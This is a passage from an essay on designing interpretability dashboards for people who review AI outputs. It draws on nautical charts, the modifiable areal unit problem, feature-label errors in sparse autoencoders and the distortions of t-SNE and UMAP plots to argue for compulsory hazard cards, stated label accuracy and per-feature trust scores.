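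The inquiry concluded that land should be visible at every scale and that relying on an outline to warn of danger is poor practice. It did not use the chart company's written answers because the company had insisted on a right to review the report. The inquiry's account of why the chart omitted the reef is therefore incomplete, but its screenshots leave little doubt about what the display showed.

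The nearest dashboard equivalent of the outline is a button labelled "show 40 more features". The race fleet's experience suggests that many overseers would press it, but that even a skilled one may not if the visible features look harmless.

### A layer that users cannot switch off

Official electronic charts already had a safeguard against this failure, but the popular racing software of the time couldn't use those charts. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets out the safeguard in its *Performance Standards for Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* (2022), which divide chart information into three groups. Users cannot remove the "display base". The "standard display" adds items such as buoys, channel boundaries and restricted areas, and if a user hides any of these, the screen must show that for as long as they are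 hidden. Everything else, including individual depth readings and place names, appears on demand.

At most zoom levels, the chart on Vestas Wind showed depth readings and a place name, which the IMO treats as optional, but left out the coastline, which is compulsory.

The display base is short. Besides the coastline, it contains isolated dangers such as rocks and overhead wires, basic information such as the scale and units, and the ship's safety contour. The contour is a depth line that separates water deep enough for the ship from water that may not be, so what counts as dangerous depends on the vessel. The mariner chooses the depth, and the defaults are cautious. If she doesn't choose one, the system uses 30 metres, and if the chart has no line at the chosen depth, the system uses the next deeper one.

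Alarms don't depend on what is on the screen. The system should base its warnings about the safety contour on the most detailed data it holds, however far out the user has zoomed. IMO recommends the 2022 standards for all equipment installed from 2029, and until then new equipment may meet the previous version. The British Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Small Vessel ECS Performance Standard (SV-ECS)* (2025) includes the same display base for smaller craft, such as workboats and fishing vessels.

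An equivalent rule for dashboards, as yet untested, would go as follows. Before ranking anything, the designer lists the features that could change the overseer's decision and sets a level for each. The screen then shows every listed feature that reaches its level, whatever its rank:

shown = top-ranked features + every feature i on the list with a(i) ≥ t(i)

Here a(i) is the feature's strength on this input and t(i) is its level. If second-language phrasing is on the list and reaches its level, the editor gets a fourth card, which she cannot hide. The check runs on all the features before any pruning, as a ship's alarms use the most detailed chart. If nobody has set a level for a feature, the default should be low, so that the system errs towards showing the feature.

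Some features signal a problem when they are inactive, but attribution graphs normally show only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. If the model invents a fact about someone, part of the explanation may be that the "can't answer" features were inactive when they should have been active. For features like these, the dashboard has to reverse the rule and show a card when the feature is unexpectedly inactive.

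The list of compulsory cards has to stay short. On yachts like Vestas Wind, depth alarms went off falsely so often that crews generally disabled them when they expected no danger. An overseer who sees too many compulsory cards can't disable them, but she can learn to ignore them.

Choosing the levels is also harder than on a chart, because a hazard may not correspond to any single feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A tendency to penalise second-language writers could be spread over several features, each too weak to reach its own level. The designer may need to set a level for their combined strength instead.

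Finally, the list can contain only hazards that somebody has thought of, so a dashboard showing no compulsory cards should not count as an all-clear. Similarly, IMO describes even the display base as "not intended to be sufficient for safe navigation".

### Which cases people get to see

A compulsory layer guards against omissions within one display, but it has no effect on which displays people see. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their published case studies are "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". They present the cases as evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and say they can't guarantee that it operates elsewhere. In one case, features for a rhyming word were active before the model began the line that would end with it. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may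 not have planned ahead, or the method may have missed the planning.

The diagrams of these successful cases are selective too. Ameisen and colleagues often leave out features that are necessary but "boring", such as those that identify a prompt as a maths problem. They chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the remaining diagram accounts for. The later *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* did score its reduced graphs. On two prompts about capital cities, they averaged 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, a stricter score that rewards only complete explanations. Researchers already knew that prompts of this kind work well, so these results are weak evidence of how such graphs would score on ordinary prompts.

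An organization choosing a dashboard should ask to see it working on outputs drawn at random from its own records. Lindsey and colleagues report a one-in-four success rate for attribution graphs, so an overseer who opened a graph for each of 20 outputs would learn something useful from about five.

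## Grouping and naming what remains

An attribution graph can still have hundreds of features after pruning, so researchers merge them into supernodes and name each supernode. Census offices similarly group households into districts. Geographers have found that the choice of districts can change the pattern on a map even when the households stay the same, and they call this the modifiable areal unit problem.

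### Redrawing the counties of Iowa

Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor named the problem in 1979. For each of Iowa's 99 counties, they compared the Republican share of the 1968 presidential vote with the share of residents over 65. The correlation, which can range from −1 to +1, was 0.35, so counties with a larger share of older residents tended to vote somewhat more Republican. They then used a computer to merge the counties into larger zones in thousands of random ways and recalculated the correlation each time.

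Researchers reran the experiment in 2026, counting residents over 60 instead, and got a correlation of 0.22 for the counties. They drew 1,000 random maps for each number of zones, merging only neighbours.

| Number of zones | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 48 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 12 | −0.18 | 0.84 |
| 6 | −0.36 | 0.99 |

With six zones, a mapmaker could show older areas voting solidly Republican or leaning the other way, without altering a single vote.

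Four invented counties of equal size, arranged in a square, are enough to show how this happens.

| County | Residents over 65 | Republican vote |
|---|---|---|
| A (north-west) | 10% | 40% |
| B (north-east) | 20% | 50% |
| C (south-west) | 20% | 30% |
| D (south-east) | 30% | 40% |

Across the four counties, age and vote are unrelated. If the mapmaker merges A with B and C with D, the older zone votes 35% Republican and the younger one 45%. If she instead merges A with C and B with D, those percentages are reversed. Each merger averages out a different part of the variation, and the variation that remains looks like a trend.

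*The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (Wong, 2004) distinguishes the effect of moving boundaries from the effect of using fewer, larger areas. Washington, D.C., was 69% non-white in the 2000 census. The average over its 188 census tracts was 72%, but the average over its 27 postal areas was 56%. Larger areas also tend to strengthen correlations. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a thesis chapter, cites a 1950 study by William Robinson in which a correlation of 0.20 across individuals rose to 0.77 across states and 0.95 across groups of states.

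Geographers have no general solution to this problem. According to *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, nobody can predict how a given change of boundaries will affect the relationship between two variables. In the thesis chapter's simulations, however, regrouping changed correlations much less when similar values lay next to each other. This fits Wong's explanation that merging areas with identical values loses no information. He recommends repeating an analysis with several sets of areas and reporting the range of results.

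The same thing can happen to the five invented features behind the detector's "AI" label. Second-language phrasing (12% of the influence) and British spelling (8%) ranked last. Suppose the screen has room for three cards. If the designer merges these two into "non-American English", the group has 20% and replaces numbered headings (15%) on the third card. If she instead merges second-language phrasing with formal connectives (40%), the "formal English" group has 52%, and the magazine editor sees only a remark about style. The percentages are added correctly in both cases, but only the first grouping gives the editor a hint that the detector may be penalising a second-language writer.

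A dashboard designer has even more freedom in grouping than a mapmaker, because features have no fixed neighbours. When the Iowa researchers allowed counties from opposite ends of the state to share a group, the lowest correlation for six groups fell from −0.36 to −0.59. Following Wong's advice, a designer could have the dashboard rank the reasons under several plausible groupings and warn the overseer only if the top three change.

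### Supernodes by hand, by rule and by language model

To build supernodes by hand, researchers read passages that activate each feature, decide which features play similar roles and choose a name for the group. This can take one to two hours per graph, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). An organization that wants a grouped graph for every doubtful output therefore needs to automate the work.

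One approach is to group and name features by fixed rules. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, a later version of the probe-prompting study, Birardi and Paulo (2026) start with a prompt such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model writes four or five related prompts, such as "A state in the United States is Texas", and the researchers record where each feature peaks. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" joins a group called "Texas". Another feature peaks on "is" in the original prompt, which makes it look like a detector for that word. But in the other prompts it also peaks on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so its name under the rules is "Say (capital)". Anyone who disagrees with a name can trace it to the threshold that produced it.

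For the Dallas prompt, the rules put 458 features into eight supernodes, while the human version on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five. Birardi and Paulo tested both by suppressing the features for another state and amplifying those for Texas, to see if the model would change its answer to Austin. It did for 40 of the 49 other states with the automatic Texas groups, for 38 with the human ones, and for none with random features. In a larger test on all pairs of states, the automatic groups redirected the answer in 73% of cases, against 0.7% for random features. The rate was 78% for books and their authors, but 19% for paintings and their painters. In these figures, a pair counts as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, with the strength tuned for each, although the random features had the same advantage.

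The swaps are good evidence that the groups affect the answer, but much weaker evidence for any particular group boundaries, because a grouping with 21 features did almost as well as one with 458.

Patel and colleagues use a language model to group features. The model reads descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes groups, then assigns the remaining features in batches, and finally merges or drops groups that seem redundant. Grouping one graph costs between about 5 and 60 cents. To evaluate the groups, a model wrote a description of each one, and another model tried to use that description to pick the group's feature from ten and, in a separate test, to pick five matching passages from ten. The table gives averages over 15 graphs that people had already grouped.

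| Grouping | Groups per graph | Features per group | Correct feature picked | Correct passages picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 6.6 | 4.9 | 67% | 82% |
| By model, top 50 features | 7.1 | 4.0 | 81% | 82% |
| By model, all features | 8.3 | 26.4 | 93% | 83% |
| By model, all features, without the final step | 11.1 | 24.3 | 92% | 82% |
| At random | – | – | 22% | 55% |

The model's advantage in picking features is partly circular, because it formed the groups from the same kind of descriptions that the test used. People and the model score equally on the passages, which are a fairer test. Skipping the final step leaves a third more groups but barely changes the scores, so these scores don't identify the right number of groups either.

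On 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". It did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew about. An overseer who saw only a group called "numbers" would learn almost nothing about how the model reached its sum.

Another risk is that a grouping checked only on ordinary inputs may fail on unusual ones, when an overseer most needs the display. In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues simplified the internal representations of small language models by clustering them or keeping only their main dimensions. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar data but often diverged on new kinds of data. Supernodes simplify a model differently, so the result does not carry over directly.

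### How a feature gets its label

Each feature in a group also has its own label, and automatic labelling usually takes three steps. Software collects the passages that activate the feature most strongly. A language model reads a few of them (five in Patel and colleagues' work) and writes a short description. Another model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the label's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

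Researchers knew before SAEs became popular that the strongest examples can mislead. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often shared an obvious theme, but the theme changed when the researchers drew the sentences from a different collection of text. They called this an interpretability illusion. Each theme was real within its own collection, so a reader who saw only one collection had no reason to doubt it.

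SAEs were meant to produce cleaner units than neurons, and often they do. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines features of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. One feature, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", worked as expected. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it made the model name coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink.

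Another feature, in a later layer, had the label "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as being about Morocco similarly responded to other words containing "mor". Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to show that such errors exist, so they don't indicate how common the errors are. They show that two features with nearly the same label can behave differently, and that an overseer could not tell from the labels which was which.

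McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often features share a label. Experts had labelled 722 features from two models by hand, using only 235 different labels. The most common, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features in 18 layers. Picking one feature out of 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An average label supplied 6.65 bits, which leaves a choice among roughly seven features (2.85 bits).

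Many of the features in this collection concern grammar, so they probably share labels more often than a random selection would. If seven features do the same job, the editor loses nothing by seeing one label for all of them, but a shared label is a problem when the features differ in a way that matters to her. For example, the experts' notes described some "plural nouns" features as active mainly in algebra and others as active in scientific writing, but the short label left this out.

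The usual score cannot detect the problem, because "plural nouns" may predict the activity of all 101 features well. McCann proposes a test, not yet run, that compares each feature with its closest neighbours. A judge sees one passage that activates only the feature and another that activates only a neighbour, and must choose the one that matches the label. A label that fits both equally well scores about 50%. With eight neighbours and four pairs of passages for each, the test takes about 32 times as much computation as an ordinary score.

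### When a feature stays silent

A label can describe every passage that activates a feature and still mislead, because the feature may not respond to other passages of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it for ten similar ones, and measured the share of new passages that activated the feature, which they call the feature's sensitivity.

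In an SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (2%) responded to a fifth or fewer, so most features with good labels passed. But the researchers had already excluded 79% of the features they sampled, either because the features were rare or because they stopped responding when the passage was shortened. These exclusions may well have removed many of the features an auditor would care about.

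Tian and colleagues also checked that the new passages were fair. Raters who did not know where each passage came from judged 79% of the failed ones indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that had activated the feature.

Larger SAEs did worse, with average sensitivity falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause is that a narrow feature can take over from a broad one. For example, a "maths" feature may not activate on a passage about algebra because a separate "algebra" feature activates instead. Extracting more features can therefore leave gaps in the existing ones, unlike adding detail to a map, where people expect the old towns to stay where they were.

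This affects the compulsory cards proposed for hazards. If the feature for second-language phrasing responds to only half of the texts with such phrasing, the editor will get no card for the other half, however low the designer sets the level. A group containing the broad feature and narrower related features should miss fewer cases, provided someone has tested the group as a whole.

A label based on activating passages also doesn't describe what the feature does next. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for features whose connections point to a coherent set of words, such as "trust" and "distrust". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma models qualified, although the share depends on cut-offs the researchers chose. In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off such a feature changed the score of its top word more than switching off a comparable feature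 did. Other features mainly influenced where the model directed its attention, which a description of their passages would not reveal. A card should therefore keep "active on" separate from "makes more likely", and leave the second line blank if nobody has tested it.

### Twenty good examples out of 10,000

Suppose a feature labelled "formal connectives" activates on 10,000 passages. The dashboard shows the 20 passages where it activates most strongly, and all 20 fit the label, but only 40% of the other 9,980 do. The label therefore fits 4,012 passages, or about 40%, although the displayed examples suggest that it fits all of them.

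The software picked the 20 passages for their strength, and the strongest passages may be the only ones that fit the label so well. A random sample would be strong evidence, because if the label fit 40% of passages, the chance that all 20 would fit is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. The invented figures below show one way the 10,000 could divide.

| Strength of activation | Passages | Average strength | Passages that fit the label |
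|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 shown | 20 | 10 | 20 (100%) |
| Strong | 980 | 6 | 892 (91%) |
| Medium | 3,000 | 3 | 1,900 (63%) |
| Weak | 6,000 | 1 | 1,200 (20%) |

Weak activations matter less than strong ones, because a feature's effect grows with its strength. Weighting each passage by its activation strength raises the share that fits the label from 40% to 59%, still far below what the 20 examples suggest.

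The editor is looking at one submission, so how often the label is right at the feature's strength in that submission is more useful to her than either average. If the feature is strong, the label is probably right, but if it is weak, there is only a one-in-five chance that the passage contains what the label describes, and she should read the highlighted words herself before relying on the card.

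The table covers only passages that activate the feature. If the collection contains 8,000 passages with formal connectives, the feature has responded to 4,012 of them and missed the rest. A full account of the label needs both shares:

accuracy when active = passages that fit and activate ÷ all passages that activate = 4,012 ÷ 10,000 = 40%

coverage = passages that fit and activate ÷ all passages that fit = 4,012 ÷ 8,000 = 50%

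Low accuracy makes a card unreliable when it appears, and low coverage makes its absence uninformative.

### Three rules and what they cost to read

These failures suggest three rules for the display. The reading times below are estimates that assume an overseer reads 240 words a minute and each example has about 16 words, roughly the length Tian and colleagues used.

Examples should come from the whole range of activation. Three passages from each of the four rows in the table would show the editor that the label fits less well as the feature weakens. The display also has to show the size of each row, because otherwise she might take the 12 passages for a fair sample. On average about eight of them (69%) would fit the label, when the true figure is 40%. Reading 12 passages takes about 50 seconds, so a screen with five cards takes about four minutes. An editor who did this for 40 submissions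 a day would spend more than two and a half hours on it.

An overseer should also be able to open any group and see its members. In a group of five features, about the average size for groups made by people, reading the labels takes a few seconds and reading three passages per feature takes a minute. For the 26-feature groups that the language model produced, reading the passages would take over five minutes. Opening a group is practical only if groups are small or the display lists the most influential members first.

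The easiest rule to follow is to print the label's accuracy and coverage on the card. One line, such as "at this strength, the label fits 1 passage in 5; the feature misses half the passages that fit the label", takes about five seconds to read, or under half a minute for five cards. Whoever prepares the dashboard does most of the work. To estimate accuracy to within about ten percentage points in each row, someone has to judge around 100 passages per row, or all 20 in the top row. This takes a little over 20 minutes of reading per feature. A language model can do most of this if a person checks a sample of its judgements. Estimating coverage requires a separate search for passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

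On a screen for approving single outputs, the accuracy line should always be visible, with the examples and group members one click away. When a label's accuracy at the current strength falls below a set level, the card should open its examples automatically, because people may not look for more detail if what they already see looks safe. The crew of Vestas Wind could have seen more by zooming in, but didn't for that reason. An auditor has fewer features to examine and more time for each, so her screen can show everything from the start.

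## Placing features on a two-dimensional map

A designer can list features or place them on a plane with similar ones close together. Researchers have made such plots since at least 2019 to give an overview of what a model has learned. A point's position on the plot is always partly wrong, because a model's features lie in a space with thousands of dimensions and a screen has two. Cartographers have a milder version of this problem, since they only have to flatten the surface of a globe.

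### Why every flat map distorts

A map projection is a rule that gives each point on the globe a position on a flat sheet. No projection can keep all distances to scale. For example, every point on the equator is about 10,000 kilometres from the North Pole, and the equator is about 40,000 kilometres long. On a flat sheet, a circle with a radius of 10,000 kilometres has a circumference of 2π × 10,000, or about 63,000 kilometres. A map that shows every distance from the pole to scale therefore makes the equator more than 50% too long.

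A projection can keep areas correct by distorting shapes, or keep angles correct by distorting areas, but it can't do both everywhere. The Mercator projection of 1569 keeps angles, so a ship on a constant compass bearing follows a straight line on the map. The circle of latitude φ is only cos φ times as long as the equator, yet the map draws both at the same length, which stretches the circle by 1/cos φ. To keep angles correct, the map must stretch by the same factor from north to south:

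length scale = 1 / cos φ

area scale = 1 / cos² φ

On a Mercator map, lengths at 60 degrees latitude look twice as large as they would at the equator and areas four times as large, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Africa is five times the size of Europe without Russia but looks only twice as large on this map, according to *Evaluating Young People's Area Estimation of Countries and Continents* (Lapon, De Maeyer and colleagues, 2019).

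### What map readers absorb

Two studies found no evidence for the belief, held by many cartographers, that people who grow up with Mercator maps come to think of Greenland and other polar regions as far larger than they are. In 2006, Sarah Battersby and Daniel Montello had American students scale the outlines of countries from memory against an outline of the United States. In 2017, Lapon and colleagues repeated the test with 61 Belgian and American students who had grown up with online maps, most of which used a version of Mercator.

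These results are weaker evidence than they seem. In the 2006 data, the correlation between a region's latitude and how much students overestimated its area was 0.39. With only 25 regions, it would have had to reach about 0.40 to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance. The regions' true areas and Mercator areas were also correlated at 0.95, so the students' estimates could hardly fit one much better than the other. Still, any Mercator effect was small compared with other errors. In 2017, the American students' estimates were on average about 3.5 times too large for Greenland but 28 times too large for Guatemala, which Mercator barely enlarges.

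*The Influence of Map Projections on People's Global-Scale Cognitive Map* (2020) reports a much larger test, with more than 130,000 participants. Their accuracy varied with the projection, but their mental maps did not mirror any single one. Montello and Battersby (2022), in *Another Look at the "Mercator Effect" on Global-Scale Cognitive Maps*, again found no Mercator effect on remembered areas. But when they asked participants in which direction a jet would leave their home city for other cities around the world, the answers showed clear signs of Mercator or a similar rectangular map. People can evidently absorb one distortion from a map and not another. Kessler and Battersby (2024), in *A critical review of cognition and perception research Involving map projections*, found only 27 relevant studies, most of which were hard to replicate and had participants who were much alike.

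The results on area offer designers little reassurance, because they concern memory and the students had seen many kinds of world map. Most students said they knew the Robinson projection best, and it distorts areas much less. An overseer, by contrast, reads distances off the plot in front of her and may never see the same features in another layout. Warning her about distortions may not be enough, since Lapon and colleagues cite earlier work by Battersby in which people who knew about a map's distortions could not correct for them accurately.

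### How t-SNE and UMAP arrange features

Most maps of features use t-SNE (2008) or UMAP (2018), both of which start with points in many dimensions. For an SAE feature, the point is usually the feature's column in the decoder matrix, W_dec, which contains 2,304 numbers for Google's Gemma-2-2B.

t-SNE first turns distances into shares. For feature i, the share that goes to feature j is

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) ÷ Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

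where d_ij is the distance between the two features, and σ_i determines how far i's neighbourhood reaches. If σ_i is 1 and the only other features are at distances 1, 2 and 3, their shares are 81%, 18% and 1%. The method chooses a different σ_i for each feature, so that all of them have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets that number, known as the perplexity.

The method then combines the two shares for each pair into one number, p_ij, and calculates a corresponding number, q_ij, from the distances on the plane. It moves the points around step by step to reduce the mismatch:

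mismatch = Σ p_ij × log(p_ij / q_ij)

If two close neighbours end up far apart on the plane, p is large and q is small, which adds a lot to the mismatch. If two features were far apart to begin with, p is almost zero and the pair adds almost nothing, so the formula does little to determine exactly how far apart they are on the plane.

UMAP links each feature to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, often 15, and then arranges the features as points so that linked ones lie close together and others further apart. A separate setting limits how tightly the points can pack, so how dense a cluster looks depends partly on the designer's choice.

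| What the overseer sees | What she can infer | What she cannot infer |
|---|---|---|
| Two features side by side | They are probably similar, which she can check | That they are certainly neighbours |
| A distinct cluster | Its members probably have more in common with each other than with the rest | How much more |
| A large or sparse cluster | Very little, because both methods adjust to local spacing | That its members are more varied |
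| A wide gap between clusters | At most, that the clusters differ | How much they differ, or which clusters are most alike |
| No isolated points | Very little | That no feature is unusual |

### Gaps that need not exist

Adding the same number to every squared distance leaves the shares unchanged. If we add 100 to the squared distances of the three features at distances 1, 2 and 3, the distances become 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44. The furthest feature was three times as far away as the nearest, and is now only 4% further. But the shares are still 81%, 18% and 1%, because the extra 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the share formula by the same factor, which cancels out. If the same change applies to every pair of features, t-SNE can draw exactly the same picture.

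In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property to prove that any t-SNE plot with clear clusters could also come from data whose clusters are arbitrarily weak. Using measurements of 2,638 cells, they built an "impostor" dataset in which the distances between points are nearly uniform, yet its plot is practically indistinguishable from that of the real data. In their preliminary experiments, UMAP behaved similarly, although it moved the clusters around.

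When all the distances are nearly equal, tiny changes in the data can also produce completely different plots. Model features may be nearly this evenly spaced. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are typically within about a degree of a right angle, so almost all pairs are about equally far apart. But related features in a trained model point in similar directions, so a feature's close neighbours are likely to be more reliable than the overall layout.

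Bergam and colleagues also drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added a single point midway between them. The new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the other points, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point, but several could significantly change the shape of its clusters.

No method can avoid every false or missing neighbour on a two-dimensional map. Suppose a feature has six close neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other. On a plane, six points around a centre always include two that are at most 60 degrees apart, and those two are no further from each other than the more distant one is from the centre. The plot must therefore either show a false pair of neighbours or push a true neighbour away. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and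 Verma, 2025) proves that for the vast majority of possible neighbour networks, the number of dimensions needed to avoid this grows with the number of points. This limit is harsher than the one cartographers face, because a small enough piece of the globe is nearly flat and a map of one town has almost no distortion.

### The case against these plots and the case for them

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis systems, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Most papers that looked for neighbours, clusters or outliers used a suitable method, but those that compared distances or densities often did not. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice. Three of the 12 practitioners interviewed said they used UMAP because they feared reviewers would criticise anything else.

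The sample covers one field. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use principal component analysis (PCA) much more often. PCA projects the points onto the two directions in which they vary most. It preserves long distances better, but Snoeck and colleagues note that such simple projections tend to destroy important structure when limited to two dimensions. Jeon and colleagues also found that about half of the papers relying on PCA used it unsuitably, so switching methods would not solve the problem by itself.

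Their review partly supports using t-SNE and UMAP. In a user study they cite, people identified clusters best with these two methods, and several benchmarks showed that both preserve local neighbourhoods well. Even Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploration. The claim that UMAP also preserves the overall layout is much less well supported. Coenen and Pearce, in *Understanding UMAP*, say that it preserves global structure better than t-SNE, but Jeon and colleagues found that researchers often rely on this claim where it does not hold.

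The evidence on outliers conflicts. Jeon and colleagues consider both methods suitable for finding outliers, because participants in the same user study found them more successfully than with PCA. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't show how extreme an outlier is. In their test on 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the ordinary transactions, while PCA kept most of them apart. Both results can be true if t-SNE separates some outliers and places others among ordinary points. An auditor could then reasonably investigate an isolated feature, but she could not conclude from a plot without isolated points that the model has no unusual features.

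### Maps of model features since 2019

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI and Google published the activation atlas, a map of what an image classifier had learned. They ran a million images through the model, recorded its activations at one random spot in each, and reduced the results to two dimensions. They then divided the plane into a grid and generated a picture for the average activation in each cell. Comparing the pictures for "wok" and "frying pan" suggested that the model associated noodles with woks. The researchers confirmed this by pasting noodles onto a photograph of a frying pan, which changed the model's answer to "wok".

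In 2024, Anthropic released interactive UMAP plots of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, readers could find others for Alcatraz and the 1906 San Francisco earthquake. It is sensible to use UMAP to browse such a neighbourhood, but not to measure how far the bridge feature is from an unrelated cluster.

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system that maps the 16,384 features an SAE extracts from one layer of Gemma-2-2B. A separate language model converts each feature's written label into 3,072 numbers, and UMAP arranges the features by those numbers rather than by their directions in the model. A feature with a wrong label will therefore be in the wrong place. For example, the feature that Ronge and colleagues found responding to "coffin" would sit among the coffee features because its label mentions coffee.

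In one example, a user searched for superheroes and found a feature whose label matched. Three other features active on the same names lay in clusters called "technical", "medical" and "scientific". The user inspected one and found that it responded to unrelated topics. A fourth, close to the original, responded to characters from film and book franchises such as Harry Potter, but not to Hercules. The map helped with the search, and the user then tested the original feature and the franchise feature on new text.

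Twelve computer science students rated the map 4.5 out of 5 on average for helping them understand how features are distributed. Li and colleagues did not measure whether that understanding was correct. They justify using UMAP partly by saying that it preserves global structure, a claim that Jeon and colleagues dispute.

### Measuring the distortion

Cartographers show distortion with Tissot's indicatrix, named after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Nicolas Tissot. It starts with tiny circles of equal size all over the globe and shows what the projection does to each one. The circles generally become ellipses, whose longest and shortest radii give the greatest and smallest stretch at that point. On a Mercator map they remain circles, but their radius at 60 degrees latitude is twice that at the equator. On the Gall-Peters map, which keeps areas correct, the ellipses all have the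 same area, but they are twice as tall as wide at the equator and twice as wide as tall at 60 degrees.

For plots of high-dimensional data, one common measure is trustworthiness, which Jarkko Venna and Samuel Kaski introduced in 2001. It penalises false neighbours, meaning points that are among a point's k nearest on the plot but not in the original space:

T(k) = 1 − [2 / (n × k × (2n − 3k − 1))] × Σ_i Σ_j (r(i,j) − k)

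In this formula, n is the number of points, and the second sum covers only the false neighbours j of point i. The term r(i,j) is j's rank by original distance from i, so a false neighbour that was farther away adds more to the sum. The fraction in front scales the result to between 0 and 1, provided k is less than half of n.

Suppose a plot has ten features and the overseer looks at the two nearest neighbours of each, so n is 10 and k is 2. Eight features have no false neighbours. The ninth has one that should rank third, which adds 3 − 2 = 1. The tenth, for second-language phrasing, has one that should rank ninth and is really the most distant feature of all, which adds 9 − 2 = 7. The fraction is 2 / (10 × 2 × 13) = 1/130, and the score is

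T(2) = 1 − 8/130 = 0.94

Half of the neighbours shown for second-language phrasing are wrong, even though the average score for the ten features is 0.94, which looks excellent. Scoring each feature separately shows the problem. The largest possible penalty for one feature is 13, so second-language phrasing scores 1 − 7/13 = 0.46, the ninth feature scores 0.92 and the other eight score 1.

Scores for individual features are closer to Tissot's ellipses, because they show where the plot is unreliable. A projection stretches neighbouring places by similar amounts, so a few dozen ellipses can describe the distortion across a whole world map. But t-SNE and UMAP move each point separately, and a reliable feature can lie beside an unreliable one, so every feature needs its own score.

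Trustworthiness also depends only on the order of distances. Bergam and colleagues built impostor data that keep this order, so a plot would get the same score for the real data and the impostor, however much it exaggerated the gaps. A high score therefore supports reading neighbours from a plot, but not distances. Trustworthiness also does not count true neighbours that the plot has pulled apart, which a companion measure, continuity, does.

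Some existing tools show such errors. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, 2020) lets analysts inspect how well a t-SNE plot preserves neighbourhoods and distances. Other tools rely on written warnings. For example, Mantis' *Read the map*, a guide to software from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns users that points next to each other on screen may not be neighbours in the data. One of the software's layout methods calculates an uncertainty for each point, but according to Mantis' *Embeddings and projection*, the map plots only the coordinates.

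A feature map could correct many of its errors when a user clicks on a point. It would list the feature's nearest neighbours in the original space, draw lines to any that lie elsewhere on the plot, and mark nearby points that are not true neighbours. The computer already has these distances, so the list takes little extra computation, and it is accurate even where the layout is not. This would suit a researcher exploring a model or an auditor looking for features related to one she suspects, but the magazine editor probably doesn't need a map.

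## Choosing colour, size and emphasis

After selecting and grouping the features, a designer has to decide how large, dark or bright to make each one. For centuries cartographers made these decisions by trial and error. Montello (2002), in *Cognitive Map-Design Research in the Twentieth Century*, notes that they often tested a design by looking at it themselves or showing it to people in the hallway. During the Second World War, Arthur Robinson oversaw several thousand maps for the Office of Strategic Services, an American intelligence agency. He realised that his design choices would affect the impression each map made and that he had no solid guidance on how. In his 1952 book *The Look of Maps*, he called for systematic research, and experiments on map symbols followed.

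### What readers can order and what they can measure

In 1967 the French cartographer Jacques Bertin described the ways a mark on a page can vary, which cartographers now call visual variables. Some of these variables let a reader rank marks, but only a few let her judge how many times larger one value is than another.

| Variable | Can readers order it? | Can they judge ratios? | Possible use on a dashboard |
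|---|---|---|---|
| Position along a scale | Yes | Yes | Comparing this week's share of "AI" labels with last week's |
| Size | Yes | Yes, though better for length than for area | A bar for a feature's contribution |
| Lightness | Yes | Roughly at best | The strength of a highlight |
| Grain (the spacing of a pattern) | Yes | No | Hatching over an area |
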